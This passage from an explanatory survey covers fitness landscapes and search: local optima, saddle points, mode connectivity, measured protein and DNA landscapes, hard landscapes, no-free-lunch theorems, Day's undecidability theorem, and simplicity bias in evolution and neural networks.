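| Share of designs that an average local optimum beats | 92% | 99% |

The five-point drawing puzzle also has ten yes-or-no choices, and its 77 optima are not far short of 93. As N grows, each design has more neighbours that might be better, so a smaller share of designs are optima. But the number of designs grows so fast that the number of optima still rises rapidly.

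The last row of the table follows from the same argument. A local optimum is the best of N + 1 random draws, so on average it beats (N + 1)/(N + 2) of all designs, a formula that Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026) give in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*. For N = 100 this is about 99% of designs, but the gain in score is small. If the score is the average of 100 contributions, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, nearly all designs score close to 0.50 and a local optimum scores about 0.57, the same as the best of 101 designs chosen at random.

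Hill climbing becomes worthwhile when K is small. Changing one site then alters only about K + 1 of the N contributions, so good designs tend to have good neighbours.

### Why the number of optima is a poor guide

A landscape can have several optima only if some pairs of changes lower the score individually but raise it together. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. Srivastava and colleagues report a proof that a landscape with n optima must contain at least n − 1 such pairs. However, these pairs need not block a search. In an example from Kaznatcheev, a search cannot switch on sites A and B directly, but it can switch on a third site C, then A and B, and then switch C off, raising the score at every step.

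This makes the number of optima a poor guide to whether a search can reach the good ones. Srivastava and colleagues compare three model landscapes:

- On a fully random landscape with four possible letters per site, as in DNA, uphill paths lead to an average optimum from about 53% of all designs when the sequences are long.
- On an NK landscape with K fixed, there are fewer optima, but the chance that any uphill path connects two distant designs falls to zero as N grows. Each site interacts with only a few others, so a blocking pair stays blocked whatever most of the remaining sites do.
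- If every score on a random landscape also includes a bonus for closeness to one chosen design, that design becomes reachable with high probability, however small the bonus.

A search can miss the highest optimum even when an uphill path leads to it. In one set of simulations that Srivastava and colleagues review, allowing a choice of more letters at each site created more uphill paths to the highest optimum but lowered the chance of reaching it, because the number of paths to other optima grew even faster.

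### Flat points in continuous spaces

Gradient descent stops where the slope is zero in every direction. Such a point is a local optimum if the error curves upwards in every direction. If the error curves downwards in even one direction, the point is a saddle, and the search can still escape.

Suppose that each direction at a flat point were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With 20 parameters, and therefore 20 directions, the chance that all of them curved upwards would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. With a million parameters, it would be about 1 in 10^301,030, and almost every flat point would be a saddle.

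The directions are not independent, though, because their curvatures all come from a single matrix of second derivatives. In *Large Deviations of Extreme Eigenvalues of Random Matrices*, Dean and Majumdar (2006) calculated that for symmetric matrices of random numbers, the chance of upward curvature in all n directions falls roughly as exp(−0.27n²). For 20 directions the chance is around 10^−48, so this kind of dependence makes local optima even rarer.

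The share of directions that lead down from a flat point depends on its error, and a search that moves downhill doesn't meet flat points at random. In *Identifying and Attacking the Saddle Point Problem in High-Dimensional Non-Convex Optimization*, Dauphin, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) located flat points in small networks trained on images and found that this share was larger where the error was higher. This suggested that gradient descent would rarely stop at a poor local optimum, because flat points with high error were mostly saddles. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, using a model from physics of randomly interacting magnets. Their derivation assumed that different paths through the network behave independently, which is false for real networks.

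Later work qualified this optimistic picture. In *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2018), Safran and Shamir proved that poor local optima exist in simple networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, even when a network of the same size could fit the data perfectly. In their experiments, training often reached these optima, although adding a few more units than the task needed made them much rarer.

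Saddle points can also slow a search. For example, the error x² − y² has a saddle at x = 0, y = 0. With a step size of 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies y by 1.2. If y starts at one millionth, it takes 76 steps to reach 1, and if it starts at exactly zero, it never moves. Du, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, constructed functions on which plain gradient descent passes one saddle after another and takes time exponential in the number of dimensions. Small random perturbations reduce this time to a fixed power of the number of dimensions. Ordinary training already includes some randomness because it estimates each gradient from a small sample of the data.

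### Mode connectivity

Surplus parameters help because they spread the solutions over a high-dimensional surface, rather than leaving them as isolated points at the bottom of separate valleys. Suppose a network has a million parameters and must produce 50,000 correct numbers, one per training example. Each example sets one condition, which typically removes one dimension from the set of solutions, so the solutions form a surface of about 950,000 dimensions.

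Experiments in 2018 found signs of such a surface. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. The error rose sharply along the straight line between two trained networks, but they found a path with a single bend along which it stayed low almost throughout. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues independently found similar paths in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*. Researchers call this property mode connectivity.

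Part of the barrier on the straight line between two networks comes from the order of their hidden units. The hidden units of a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so two networks may hold much the same solution in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reordered the units of one network to match the other. This almost removed the barrier for sufficiently wide networks trained on small images, but not for narrower ones.

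The results of 2014 to 2018 therefore support a weaker claim, that poor local optima do not usually stop the training of a network with many surplus parameters. No general theorem covers networks as people actually train them. A connected region of low error can also contain many different designs, since networks along a low-error path can give different answers on new data. Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of several such networks to build a more accurate ensemble.

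### Landscapes measured in the laboratory

Biologists can test the theory of discrete landscapes by making many variants of a molecule and measuring each one. In an early experiment that Srivastava and colleagues describe, five mutations together made a bacterial enzyme much better at resisting an antibiotic. The experimenters measured all 32 combinations of these mutations and found that resistance rose at every step in only 18 of the 120 orders in which the mutations can arise.

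Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor*, measured a much larger landscape. TetR is a protein that binds to a short stretch of DNA and switches off a neighbouring gene. The researchers varied eight positions of that stretch, each with four possible letters, which gives 65,536 variants. The neighbouring gene made a fluorescent protein, so a dimmer cell meant stronger repression by TetR.

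The measured landscape has 17,765 variants and 2,092 local optima, or peaks. Only 58 peaks repress the gene more strongly than the natural sequence. In computer simulations of evolution on this landscape, about 20% of populations reached one of these 58. The simulations assume that stronger repression is always better for the bacterium, which is true only in some environments.

The measurements cover only 27% of the possible variants, which affects the number of peaks. Each variant has 24 neighbours, so on a complete random landscape 1 variant in 25, or 4%, would be a peak. The measured share is 12%, but the average variant had data for only about eight neighbours, so many apparent peaks may have a better neighbour that nobody measured. A fairer comparison keeps the gaps and shuffles the measured values among the variants. The shuffled landscapes had 2,721 peaks on average, and the real one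 had only 23% fewer, so it is rugged by this test. The gaps may also hide uphill paths, so the 20% could be too low or too high.

Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) did the same for three proteins that each regulate many genes, in *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*. They covered 49% to 66% of the variants. Each landscape had more than 2,000 peaks, and about 10% of simulated populations reached a peak stronger than the natural sequence.

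A 10% or 20% chance of reaching a high peak may be poor for a natural population, but it is quite good for a designer who can restart a search from new random points. If each run succeeds independently with probability 0.2, ten runs give an 89% chance of at least one success. If the probability is 0.1, the chance is 65%.

Papkou and colleagues measured a nearly complete fitness landscape for nine DNA positions in *folA*, a gene for an essential *E. coli* enzyme, by testing how well mutants grew in the presence of an antibiotic that attacks the enzyme. The review *How far can you go?* gives the total as more than 260,000 mutants, of which 17,774 were viable. Papkou and colleagues report 514 peaks in *A Rugged yet Easily Navigable Fitness Landscape* (2023). According to Srivastava and colleagues, the high peaks share a single very large set of starting points from which uphill paths lead to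 them. A population that starts in this set can reach many good peaks, and which one it reaches depends on chance.

### What makes a landscape navigable

Recent theory explains some of this by grouping designs that do the same thing. Many RNA sequences, for example, fold into the same shape. If single mutations connect a set of such sequences, a population can drift through the set without losing fitness and try the neighbours of every member.

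Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, apply Kauffman's ranking argument to these sets. If each shape or other trait is given a random fitness, a connected set that borders ε different traits is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1). A set that borders 99 traits therefore has a 1% chance of being a peak, even if each sequence in it borders only a few. The formula closely matched simulations on nine biological and abstract models. They also found that landscapes whose sets border few traits on average are unlikely to have uphill paths to the highest peak. Connected solutions seem to help here much as they do in neural networks, by letting the search move sideways, which gives it more chances to find a way up.

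In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) simulated evolution on random fitness landscapes for 12-letter RNA sequences. More than 80% of populations found the highest peak under the pairing rule that natural RNA mostly follows. That share is far above the figures for regulatory DNA, but the problem was also much easier, because the roughly 17 million possible sequences fold into only a few dozen shapes.

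Large connected sets of equally fit designs can also slow a search. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues cite a model of two-dimensional body shapes in which 32% of simulated searches were still drifting among equally fit shapes after a million steps, while the other 68% ended at local peaks.

They therefore propose to judge a landscape by where searches end up. For each peak, they multiply the probability of reaching it by its height relative to the highest peak, then add up the results and subtract the total from 1. Suppose there are two peaks, with relative heights of 1 and 0.6. If 80% of searches reach the higher one, the measure is 1 − (0.8 + 0.12) = 0.08. If only 20% do, it is 0.32, although the peaks have the same heights. This is a sensible way to compare landscapes, but it offers little help in predicting a search, because estimating the probabilities requires running the search many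 times first.

### When even a local optimum is out of reach

All of this assumes that an uphill search reaches some optimum within a reasonable time. Kaznatcheev showed in *Computational complexity is an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019) that this assumption can fail. On what the paper calls an easy landscape, the number of steps to a local optimum grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of sites. On a hard landscape it grows faster than any such power, so with enough sites the search cannot reach a local optimum in any practical amount of time.

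Some hard landscapes have only one optimum. *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology* (Kaznatcheev, 2020) gives an example with six sites in which the search always takes the best available step. It starts at 000000, and the optimum is 000011. Two uphill steps would be enough, but the search takes 14. The first six steps change only the first four sites. The next two switch on the last two sites, which changes the effects of the first four, and six more steps return those four to 0000.

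Adding two sites makes the search go through the whole previous path twice, with two steps in between. The number of steps therefore grows from 2 to 6 to 14 to 30, and is 2^(n+1) − 2 for 2n sites. With 120 sites, that is about 2.3 × 10^18 steps. At one step per second, the climb would take about five times the age of the universe, even though a short uphill path always exists.

Choosing uphill steps at random avoids this particular trap, but other single-peaked landscapes trap random climbers too. Kaznatcheev's 2013 paper proved that some NK landscapes, with K as low as 2, have starting points from which every uphill path to any local optimum is exponentially long.

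The proof encodes a known hard problem as an NK landscape. In that problem, each condition involves two yes-or-no variables and has a weight, and the aim is to maximise the total weight of the satisfied conditions. The NK landscape has one site for each variable and one extra site for each condition. Each extra site's contribution depends on its own state and on its condition's two variables, so K = 2 is enough. Once all the extra sites are on, climbing the landscape is the same as climbing in the original problem, which was already known to have exponentially long paths.

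A stronger result covers every possible method, including those that accept losses, keep large populations or recombine designs. Finding a local optimum on NK landscapes with K = 2 is as hard as any problem in PLS (polynomial local search), the class of problems in which a computer can quickly check whether a candidate has a better neighbour. Most researchers believe that some problems in PLS have no fast solution, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no method can quickly find a local optimum on all of these landscapes.

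Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, found exponentially long climbs in much simpler problems. Their variables form a chain of overlapping groups of at most four, and each interaction falls within one group. From a certain starting point, every search that accepts only single improving changes needs exponentially many steps. The difficulty comes from the search method, because a computer can easily find the best design overall by working along the chain one group at a time.

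Other structures guarantee short climbs. Kaznatcheev and Volgering report that if the interactions form a tree, so that no chain of interacting pairs closes into a loop, no uphill path on d sites is longer than d(d + 1)/2 steps, or 7,260 steps for 120 sites. *Vertex cover number of valued constraints is a structural parameter* (2026) adds a guarantee for landscapes in which every interaction involves at least one member of a small set of sites. If that set stays fixed in size while other sites are added, the time needed by a search that always takes the best step grows only in proportion to the number of sites.

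### Improvement without end on a finite landscape

A finite landscape has a best design, so improvement must eventually stop. But on a hard landscape, where the search cannot reach even a local optimum in any realistic time, a better neighbour is always available in practice. Kaznatcheev concludes that evolution can be open-ended on a finite landscape without a changing environment or a growing design space.

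The improvements become smaller relative to the score. A search that always takes the best step soon reaches a design whose neighbours are at most, say, 1% better, but it cannot always quickly reach one whose neighbours offer only a vanishingly small gain. On the winding landscape, the relative gain at step t is about 1/t, so the score doubles between steps 100 and 200, and doubling it again takes another 200 steps. Kaznatcheev suggests that hard landscapes could explain a similar power law in long-running bacterial experiments.

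Gradient methods have a comparable limit. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) showed that finding, at very high precision, a point where gradient descent would stop is as hard as a class of problems that computer scientists also believe to be intractable. Gradient descent can quickly reach moderate precision, which is usually all an engineer needs.

The main weakness of these results is that they describe worst cases. Kaznatcheev shows that hard landscapes exist, but not how common they are. According to the thesis, hard cases are probably scarce among NK landscapes with randomly drawn contributions, but frequent if landscapes with short descriptions are more likely than others. Its candidate examples from biology are weak evidence. For one yeast gene, two of the 207 single mutants measured were clearly fitter than the original, so the gene was not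 at a peak. But the nearest peak could have been one mutation away. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues also warn that the models greatly simplify natural evolution, and that nobody knows whether such landscapes occur in nature.

Even so, the theorems imply that a search can keep improving throughout a long run even in a limited space, and that it may still be far from any optimum when its improvement is no longer noticeable.

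### Searching without a slope

On a hard landscape the search can always improve, but the route is too long. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) instead studies a search that has nothing to guide it until it is almost finished. In its model, a DNA sequence of length L performs a new function only if it is close enough to a target sequence. All other sequences are equally fit, so mutations accumulate at random.

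Suppose L = 1,000 and the current sequence differs from the target at 10 positions. A random mutation hits one of those positions with probability 10/1,000 and changes it to the right letter one time in three, so it helps with probability 1/300. It damages a correct position with probability 990/1,000. Harmful mutations are therefore almost 300 times as likely as helpful ones, and the sequence drifts away from the target. The two kinds are equally likely only when three quarters of the positions differ, which is also the average for a random sequence.

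Chatterjee and colleagues prove that the expected search time is exponential in L unless the target region is wide enough to extend to that balance point. Even a region that includes every sequence with up to half its positions wrong is too narrow. The expected time remains exponential when the search starts a few mutations away from the region, because most searches drift off. Running many independent searches from distant starting points also leaves the time exponential, unless the number of searches is itself exponential. They argue that recombination speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to L.

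Search time becomes polynomial in the sequence length L under regeneration, in which some process keeps supplying fresh copies of a starting sequence that is within a fixed number k of mutations from the target. Gene duplication could supply these copies in nature. With L = 1,000 and k = 2, there are 3,000 possible single mutations. The chance that the first is one of the two correct ones and the second is the other is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or 1 in 4.5 million. Bacteria could plausibly make millions of attempts, whereas the number of possible sequences has 603 digits. Doubling L makes each attempt only four times less likely to succeed.

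The result depends on the assumption that the landscape is flat. Chatterjee and colleagues defend this simplification as generous to the search, because it removes the local optima where a search could get stuck on a rugged landscape. But it also removes any overall trend that might guide the search towards better regions. Where partial solutions score better than none, as in the measured landscapes, search times can be far shorter. The result is therefore most relevant to designs that are worthless until nearly complete. If the next useful design is only a few changes away, a search for such designs does better by returning repeatedly to a promising design than by letting one line of descent wander.

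### What "no free lunch" implies

In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved that any two search methods that never score the same design twice perform equally well when averaged over all possible objective functions.

Averaged over all possible landscapes, hill-climbing does no better than deliberately walking downhill. A space of three designs, A, B and C, shows why. If each design scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible landscapes. A search that tries A and then B finds a 1 on six of them. A search that tries A and then uses its score to choose between B and C also succeeds on six, because A's score carries no information about the other two.

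This doesn't rule out search methods that do better than random sampling on practical problems, because those problems are not drawn evenly from all possible landscapes. With 100 yes-or-no choices and scores of 0 or 1, there are 2^(2^100) landscapes. Evaluator programs of up to a billion bits can describe fewer than 2^1,000,000,001 of them. Almost all the landscapes in the average therefore have no evaluator that anyone could ever write down.

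Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001), in *The No Free Lunch and Problem Description Length*, showed that the equality holds for a smaller collection of equally likely landscapes exactly when shuffling any landscape's scores among its designs always gives a landscape in the collection. Antenna design fails this condition, because shuffling would give almost identical wires unrelated performance.

The theorems also concern averages, and they count only the designs scored, not the computer time needed to choose them. *The SLO Hierarchy of Pseudo-Boolean Functions and Runtime of Evolutionary Algorithms* (2026) cites separate worst-case limits for a method whose only information about the landscape comes from scoring designs. For N yes-or-no choices, such a method needs about 2^(N−1) scores to find the best design and on the order of √N × 2^(N/2) to find any local optimum. With N = 100, these are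 roughly 6 × 10^29 and 10^16.

The theorems imply that a search can beat random sampling only if its way of moving suits the landscape. Neither computation nor ingenuity can replace that match, and a method that works well on one class of problems is not guaranteed to work well on another. Shuffling the scores in a measured landscape removes the match but keeps the same set of scores. For the three *E. coli* regulators, Westmann and colleagues found that simulated populations reached strong peaks significantly more often on the real landscapes than on comparable random ones.

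## Theory: what can be predicted without running the search

Theorems about landscapes bound how quickly a search can improve. A separate body of theory concerns how much someone who knows a search's exact rules could predict about its results without running it. Some of this work proves that no general method can answer certain questions. Other work shows that the typical result is easier to guess than one might expect, because simple designs turn up far more often than complicated ones.

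### Day's theorem

Day (2011), in *Computability, Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and an inherent limit*, asks whether the influenza strain of 1918 will ever cause another pandemic. Poor data and chance events make this hard to answer in practice, but Day sets them aside and supposes that biologists have a perfect model, which calculates the next generation of the virus population from the current one.

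If the model allows only a few strains, the number of possible populations is finite and the model must eventually repeat itself, so biologists can answer the question by running it until then and checking whether the 1918 strain came back. But even the smallest of the virus's eight genome segments has about 800 letters, which gives 4^800, or about 4 × 10^481, possible versions. Day therefore treats the number of possible populations as infinite. He calls evolution open-ended if the population never returns to an earlier state or, when chance plays a part, if at least one new state becomes possible in every generation. This definition is weaker than that of Hughes and colleagues, since a program that counts upwards forever would meet it.

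The theorem needs every population state to have its own whole number. DNA has four letters, so one can list all sequences by length and then alphabetically (A, C, G, T, AA, AC and so on), list all the populations they can form, and number them 1, 2, 3 and onwards. Evolution then becomes a sequence of whole numbers, E(n + 1) = G(E(n)), where G is the rule that turns one generation into the next. (An appendix to *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit* (2011) uses powers of prime numbers instead. As printed, that scheme gives the sequences C and CA the same number, but the alphabetical list avoids the problem and the theorem survives.)

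Day calls a theory *negation-complete* if it can establish, for every state, whether evolution will ever reach that state. He calls evolution *progressive* if there is a computable way to renumber the states so that the number rises at every step. He proves that a negation-complete theory is possible exactly when evolution is progressive.

To prove the first direction, suppose that evolution is progressive and that its numbers begin 2, 5, 6, 9. It will never reach state 7, because none of the first three numbers is 7, the fourth is greater than 7, and the numbers never fall. The same method takes at most k steps to determine whether evolution will ever reach a given state k.

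For the other direction, suppose that a theory can answer every such question. One can then construct a rising set of numbers by taking the states in their original order and asking of each whether evolution ever reaches it. If it never does, the state gets the next unused odd number. If it does, one runs the model until the state appears and gives it twice the number of that step. For example, if evolution visits states 3, 1, 6 and 2 in that order and never visits 4 or 5, the new numbers are:

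| Original number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at which evolution reaches it | 2 | 4 | 1 | never | never | 3 |
| New number | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

In the new numbering, evolution goes 2, 4, 6, 8, which rises at every step.

"Progressive" means little in this construction, because the new number only records when a state arrives and need not correspond to fitness, size or complexity. Day accepts this, and suggests that some readers may prefer to treat the theorem as a definition of progress. He also expects the theorem to be hard to use in practice, because proving that evolution is progressive may be no easier than constructing the complete theory.

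### The link to the halting problem

The theorem would be of little interest if every process were progressive, but Day uses the halting problem to show that some are not. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

A process can number all programs and run them in rounds, with round n running the first n programs for n steps each. When a program first stops, the process prints that program's number, and the printed numbers are the process's states. Each state determines the next, because one can rerun the process until it prints the current number and then continue to the next one. The process reaches state 7 if and only if program 7 stops, so a negation-complete theory of the process would solve the halting problem. Waiting can't rule out state 7, because program 7 may stop only after billions of higher-numbered programs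 have stopped.

If the process eventually reaches the state, anyone who runs it for long enough will see this happen, but it can be impossible to establish that the process will never reach it.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues apply the same idea to adaptation. They count an organism as adapted if a short program can compute the environment from the organism's state. They construct a system that holds the wrong information until a chosen program halts, and the right information from then on. Anyone who could predict when every such system adapts could also solve the halting problem.

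Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' theorem that steadily growing complexity requires undecidability is compatible with Day's theorem that a steadily rising quantity makes every question answerable, because Day's quantity must be computable and theirs, the complexity of a state, is not. It may be impossible to tell which states of a process are complex even when it is easy to tell which states the process will visit.

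### How much this implies for real searches

Both proofs show that undecidable processes exist, but not that natural evolution or any practical design search is one of them. Day's theorem concerns only a single theory that answers every question about an unlimited future. It does not rule out a theory that answers nearly all the questions anyone would ask, or complete theories of short periods or restricted sets of outcomes.

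It is sometimes easy to tell, without running a search, that it will never produce a certain design. For example, an antenna search that discards every wire longer than ten centimetres will never return a longer one, however unpredictable its designs are in other ways.

Real searches are also finite. A deterministic search that ran forever in a finite design space would eventually repeat itself, so in principle one could list everything it visits. Day replies that such a list is useless when the space is enormous. He considers a series of ever larger finite spaces, in which evolution follows the same path for longer and longer before it starts to repeat. He counts a question as decidable only if the number of steps needed to answer it does not depend on the size of the space. The theorem holds again under this stricter requirement, though Day only sketches the proof.

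This extends the theorem to large finite spaces, but a real search has one fixed size, and the theorem does not estimate how long a particular question would take to answer at that size. Results about running time, such as Kaznatcheev's on hard landscapes, are more useful for that.

Day also proves a version of the theorem for random evolution, in which a state counts as reachable if it has a nonzero probability of occurring at some time. An engineer would rather know whether that probability exceeds a threshold, such as one in a thousand. Day leaves the threshold version as a conjecture in the appendices to *Computability, Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem, and an inherent limit*.

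Day's theorem applies only to predictions deduced from a model. Doctors can still predict from experience that bacteria will evolve resistance to a new antibiotic. Day argues that the limit usually extends to coarser questions, such as whether any strain will ever cause a pandemic as severe as that of 1918, because these also depend on which genotypes evolution reaches. But the theorem shows only that not all such questions can be answered, so a particular coarse question may have an easy answer even if the fine detail is unpredictable.

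### Computational irreducibility

Undecidability concerns unlimited time, but the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility applies to finite runs, so it is closer to the designer's problem. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to learn its state after a million steps is to carry out the million steps. The flight of a ball in a vacuum is reducible, because a formula gives its position at any time.

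In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld tested whether irreducible processes can still be predicted in outline. They used cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules.

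For each rule, they tried to merge neighbouring cells into groups, discard some detail and find a new rule that the groups obey exactly. They succeeded for 240 of the 256. Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. But if one divides the row into groups of three and marks a group only when all three cells are 1, the marks follow a simple rule. Every three steps, a group stays marked only if both neighbouring groups were also marked, so a stretch of marked groups loses one at each end. A stretch of 20 marked groups will be gone after 30 steps, whatever the rest of the row does.

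Rule 110 is a harder case and can carry out any computation. Apart from its mirror images and equivalents, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other rule among the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible. They still found a coarse prediction for it, that the pattern 01010 can never appear after the start. The prediction is trivial, but it shows that one can sometimes prove that something will never happen, even in a process that is unpredictable in detail.

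Every attempt failed for sixteen rules, perhaps only because the available computers could not try large enough groups. The experiment shows that exact coarse rules of this kind are possible, but nobody has found them for a search over antennas or neural networks, so a designer cannot expect to have them.

More recent work has tried to connect undecidability with open-endedness. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* simulates networks of 100 on-off nodes, each updated by a random rule that depends on a few other nodes. It runs 1,000 networks per setting for a million steps each. The score, Ω, is high when a network keeps moving among several long-lasting cycles, and zero when it settles into one cycle or produces novelty without repetition.

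With regular updating, ordinary networks scored zero because they have finitely many states and no randomness, so they must end in a single cycle. Networks that occasionally switched between two sets of rules scored highest when nodes had few inputs, and networks with context-dependent rules scored highest when nodes had many. The paper calls such mechanisms "undecidability-adjacent", but the comparison cannot support a link to undecidability. All the added mechanisms introduced randomness, which is enough by itself to move a network out of a cycle. The advantage of switching rules also disappeared when updates were irregular and the number of inputs varied more widely between nodes.

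### Why simple designs are common

Tossing a coin for each digit produces the 1,000-digit string 010101… with probability 2^−1000, or about 10^−301, the same as for any other binary string of that length. Now suppose a computer runs the random digits as a program. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, point out that a 21-character program can produce this string by printing "01" 500 times. At eight bits per character the program takes 168 bits, so random bits produce it with probability 2^−168, or about 3 × 10^−51. This probability is still tiny, but it is more than 10^250 times the probability from coin tosses alone. A string without any pattern gains nothing, because its shortest program has to contain the whole string.

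Genomes and network weights resemble programs because growth or computation turns them into a shape or a behaviour. Simple behaviours tend to leave more of the settings free. If a design has 100 yes-or-no settings and a behaviour needs particular values for only 20 of them, about one random design in a million will show it. A behaviour that needs particular values for 60 settings will appear in about one in 10^18. Researchers call this tendency for random designs to show simple behaviours more often *simplicity bias*.

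For many such systems, the probability P(p) that random settings produce behaviour p obeys the bound

P(p) ≤ 2^(−aK(p) − b).

Here K(p) is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of p, often made by measuring how much a compression program can shorten p. The constants a and b depend on the system but not on p. With a = 1 and b = 0, a behaviour that takes 20 bits to describe has a probability of at most one in a million, and one that takes 40 bits has at most one in a trillion. The derivation assumes, among other things, that there are far more settings than behaviours and that the rules connecting them are simple.

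The bound only sets a maximum probability, so a simple behaviour can still be rare. But the behaviours that random sampling produces usually have probabilities close to that maximum.

In an evolving population, mutation's bias towards certain designs can outweigh selection, because selection can only act on designs that have already appeared. Suppose one design arises once in 1,000 mutations and a slightly better one once in a billion. After a million mutations, the first will have appeared about 1,000 times and the second almost certainly not at all.

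### Tests in biology

Johnston and colleagues tested this with a simple model of protein assembly, in which simulated square tiles stick together into shapes. The genome specified which tile edges bind to each other. Fitness was highest for shapes made of 16 tiles, and all 13,079,255 such shapes were equally fit. The 17 with the most rotational symmetry, about one in a million, made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the evolving populations. How frequently each shape evolved closely matched its frequency among 100 million random genomes. Selection did not favour symmetry, so the bias must have come from the way genomes produce shapes.

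About 34,000 real protein complexes show a similar pattern, with symmetrical arrangements that need few kinds of binding surface being much more common than complicated ones. This is weaker evidence, because symmetry may also benefit the organism, and nobody can rerun the evolution of proteins with that benefit removed.

RNA allowed a more direct comparison. RNA strands of 30 letters can fold into about three million shapes, but a database of natural RNA contained only 17,603 of them. The frequencies of these shapes in nature correlated with their frequencies among random sequences (0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). For strands of 100 letters, with the shapes grouped into broad types, the correlation was 0.92. These correlations are striking because random sequences have no history of selection. Selection could still affect which sequences survive within each shape.

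Johnston and colleagues studied patterns over time, rather than shapes, in a model of cell division in yeast. They varied the model's 156 biochemical parameters at random and recorded how the level of one molecular complex rose and fell. The natural pattern was both the simplest they found and the most common.

They expect the bias to be weak for traits that depend on small contributions from many genes, and to matter most for new forms that arise over long periods. A later study, *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection*, found simplicity bias in biomorphs, the branching figures that Richard Dawkins created as a simplified model of how bodies develop. According to the study, clear evidence from real development will be harder to obtain, because biologists have much less data on development than on RNA or proteins.

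### Tests in neural networks

A network with surplus parameters can fit its training data with an enormous number of different functions, most of which would fail on new data. Yet trained networks usually generalise well. Either gradient descent finds the functions that generalise, or most of the weight settings that fit the data already produce such functions.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) compared the two explanations. They trained networks on 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, stopping once a network classified every image correctly. They then recorded its answers on 100 new images. Only about one in 10^25 of the 2^100 possible sets of answers contains three errors or fewer.

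The study repeated the training a million times from random starting weights. The intended comparison was with networks whose random weights happened to fit the training images, but these are far too rare to find by trial. The study instead drew a million samples from a Gaussian process, an approximation that becomes exact as a network's layers become infinitely wide.

Gradient descent and random sampling mostly gave the same sets of answers. Both found the same 913 sets, which accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random samples. For the more common sets, the two methods' probabilities usually differed by less than a factor of ten. Average error was also similar, at 1.88% for gradient descent and 1.61% for random sampling. Mingard and colleagues obtained broadly similar results with other kinds of networks, other gradient methods, and data on clothing, film reviews and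 radar signals.

The match broke down when Mingard and colleagues gave 20% of the training images random labels. Gradient descent still found nearly all the solutions that were common under random sampling, but only 24.3% of its runs ended in one of them, and its error was 13.4%, compared with 5.8% for random sampling. They attribute this to a weaker bias. Noisy data has no simple explanation, so no small group of solutions dominates, and the details of the training method matter more.

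Training details affected performance on clean data as well. In one experiment, estimating each gradient from 512 examples instead of 32 raised the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. That difference is negligible compared with the range of possible answers, but an engineer would consider it large. Mingard and colleagues also cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who sampled finite-width networks without the Gaussian approximation and found larger differences from ordinary training.

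These experiments used small networks, two-way classifications and at most 100 test images. They are good evidence that, on such tasks, the relation between weights and behaviour accounts for most of the preference for solutions that work on new data. They do not show that this is true of large language models or reinforcement learning. If the explanation holds more widely, evolutionary and gradient methods applied to the same network should often find similar behaviour, but only direct comparisons can test this.

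### What a designer can predict

The most practical way to apply this theory is to generate random designs, keep those that meet the requirements and count how often each behaviour occurs. The common behaviours are good guesses for what a search will return. For example, random settings often produced Watson and Ficici's spinning robots.

Counting works best for choosing between designs that score about equally well. It is a poor guide to how high the score will eventually go, because a search that builds on earlier gains can reach designs that random sampling would never produce. A million samples will usually miss any behaviour much rarer than one in a million, so finding no exploit among them is weak evidence that a long search will find none.

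Simplicity bias also operates regardless of what the designer wanted, so if the easiest way to score well is a simple exploit, the bias favours the exploit. To exclude a particular outcome, a designer does better to build the restriction into the search, as with the limit on wire length, than to rely on the outcome being improbable.

The exact design usually cannot be predicted without running the search. Theory can suggest that a robot will probably spin, but not which settings it will have. Experiments are needed to measure how much such details vary from one seed to another.

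## Experiments that reward novelty instead of the goal

Researchers use the term *deception* for cases where a score rises along a path that leads away from the solution. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives the example of a Chinese finger trap, where pulling your fingers apart looks like progress, but you can only get free by first pushing them together. The star in the five-point drawing puzzle is a small example of deception, because the search has to give up a line before it can reach a pentagon.

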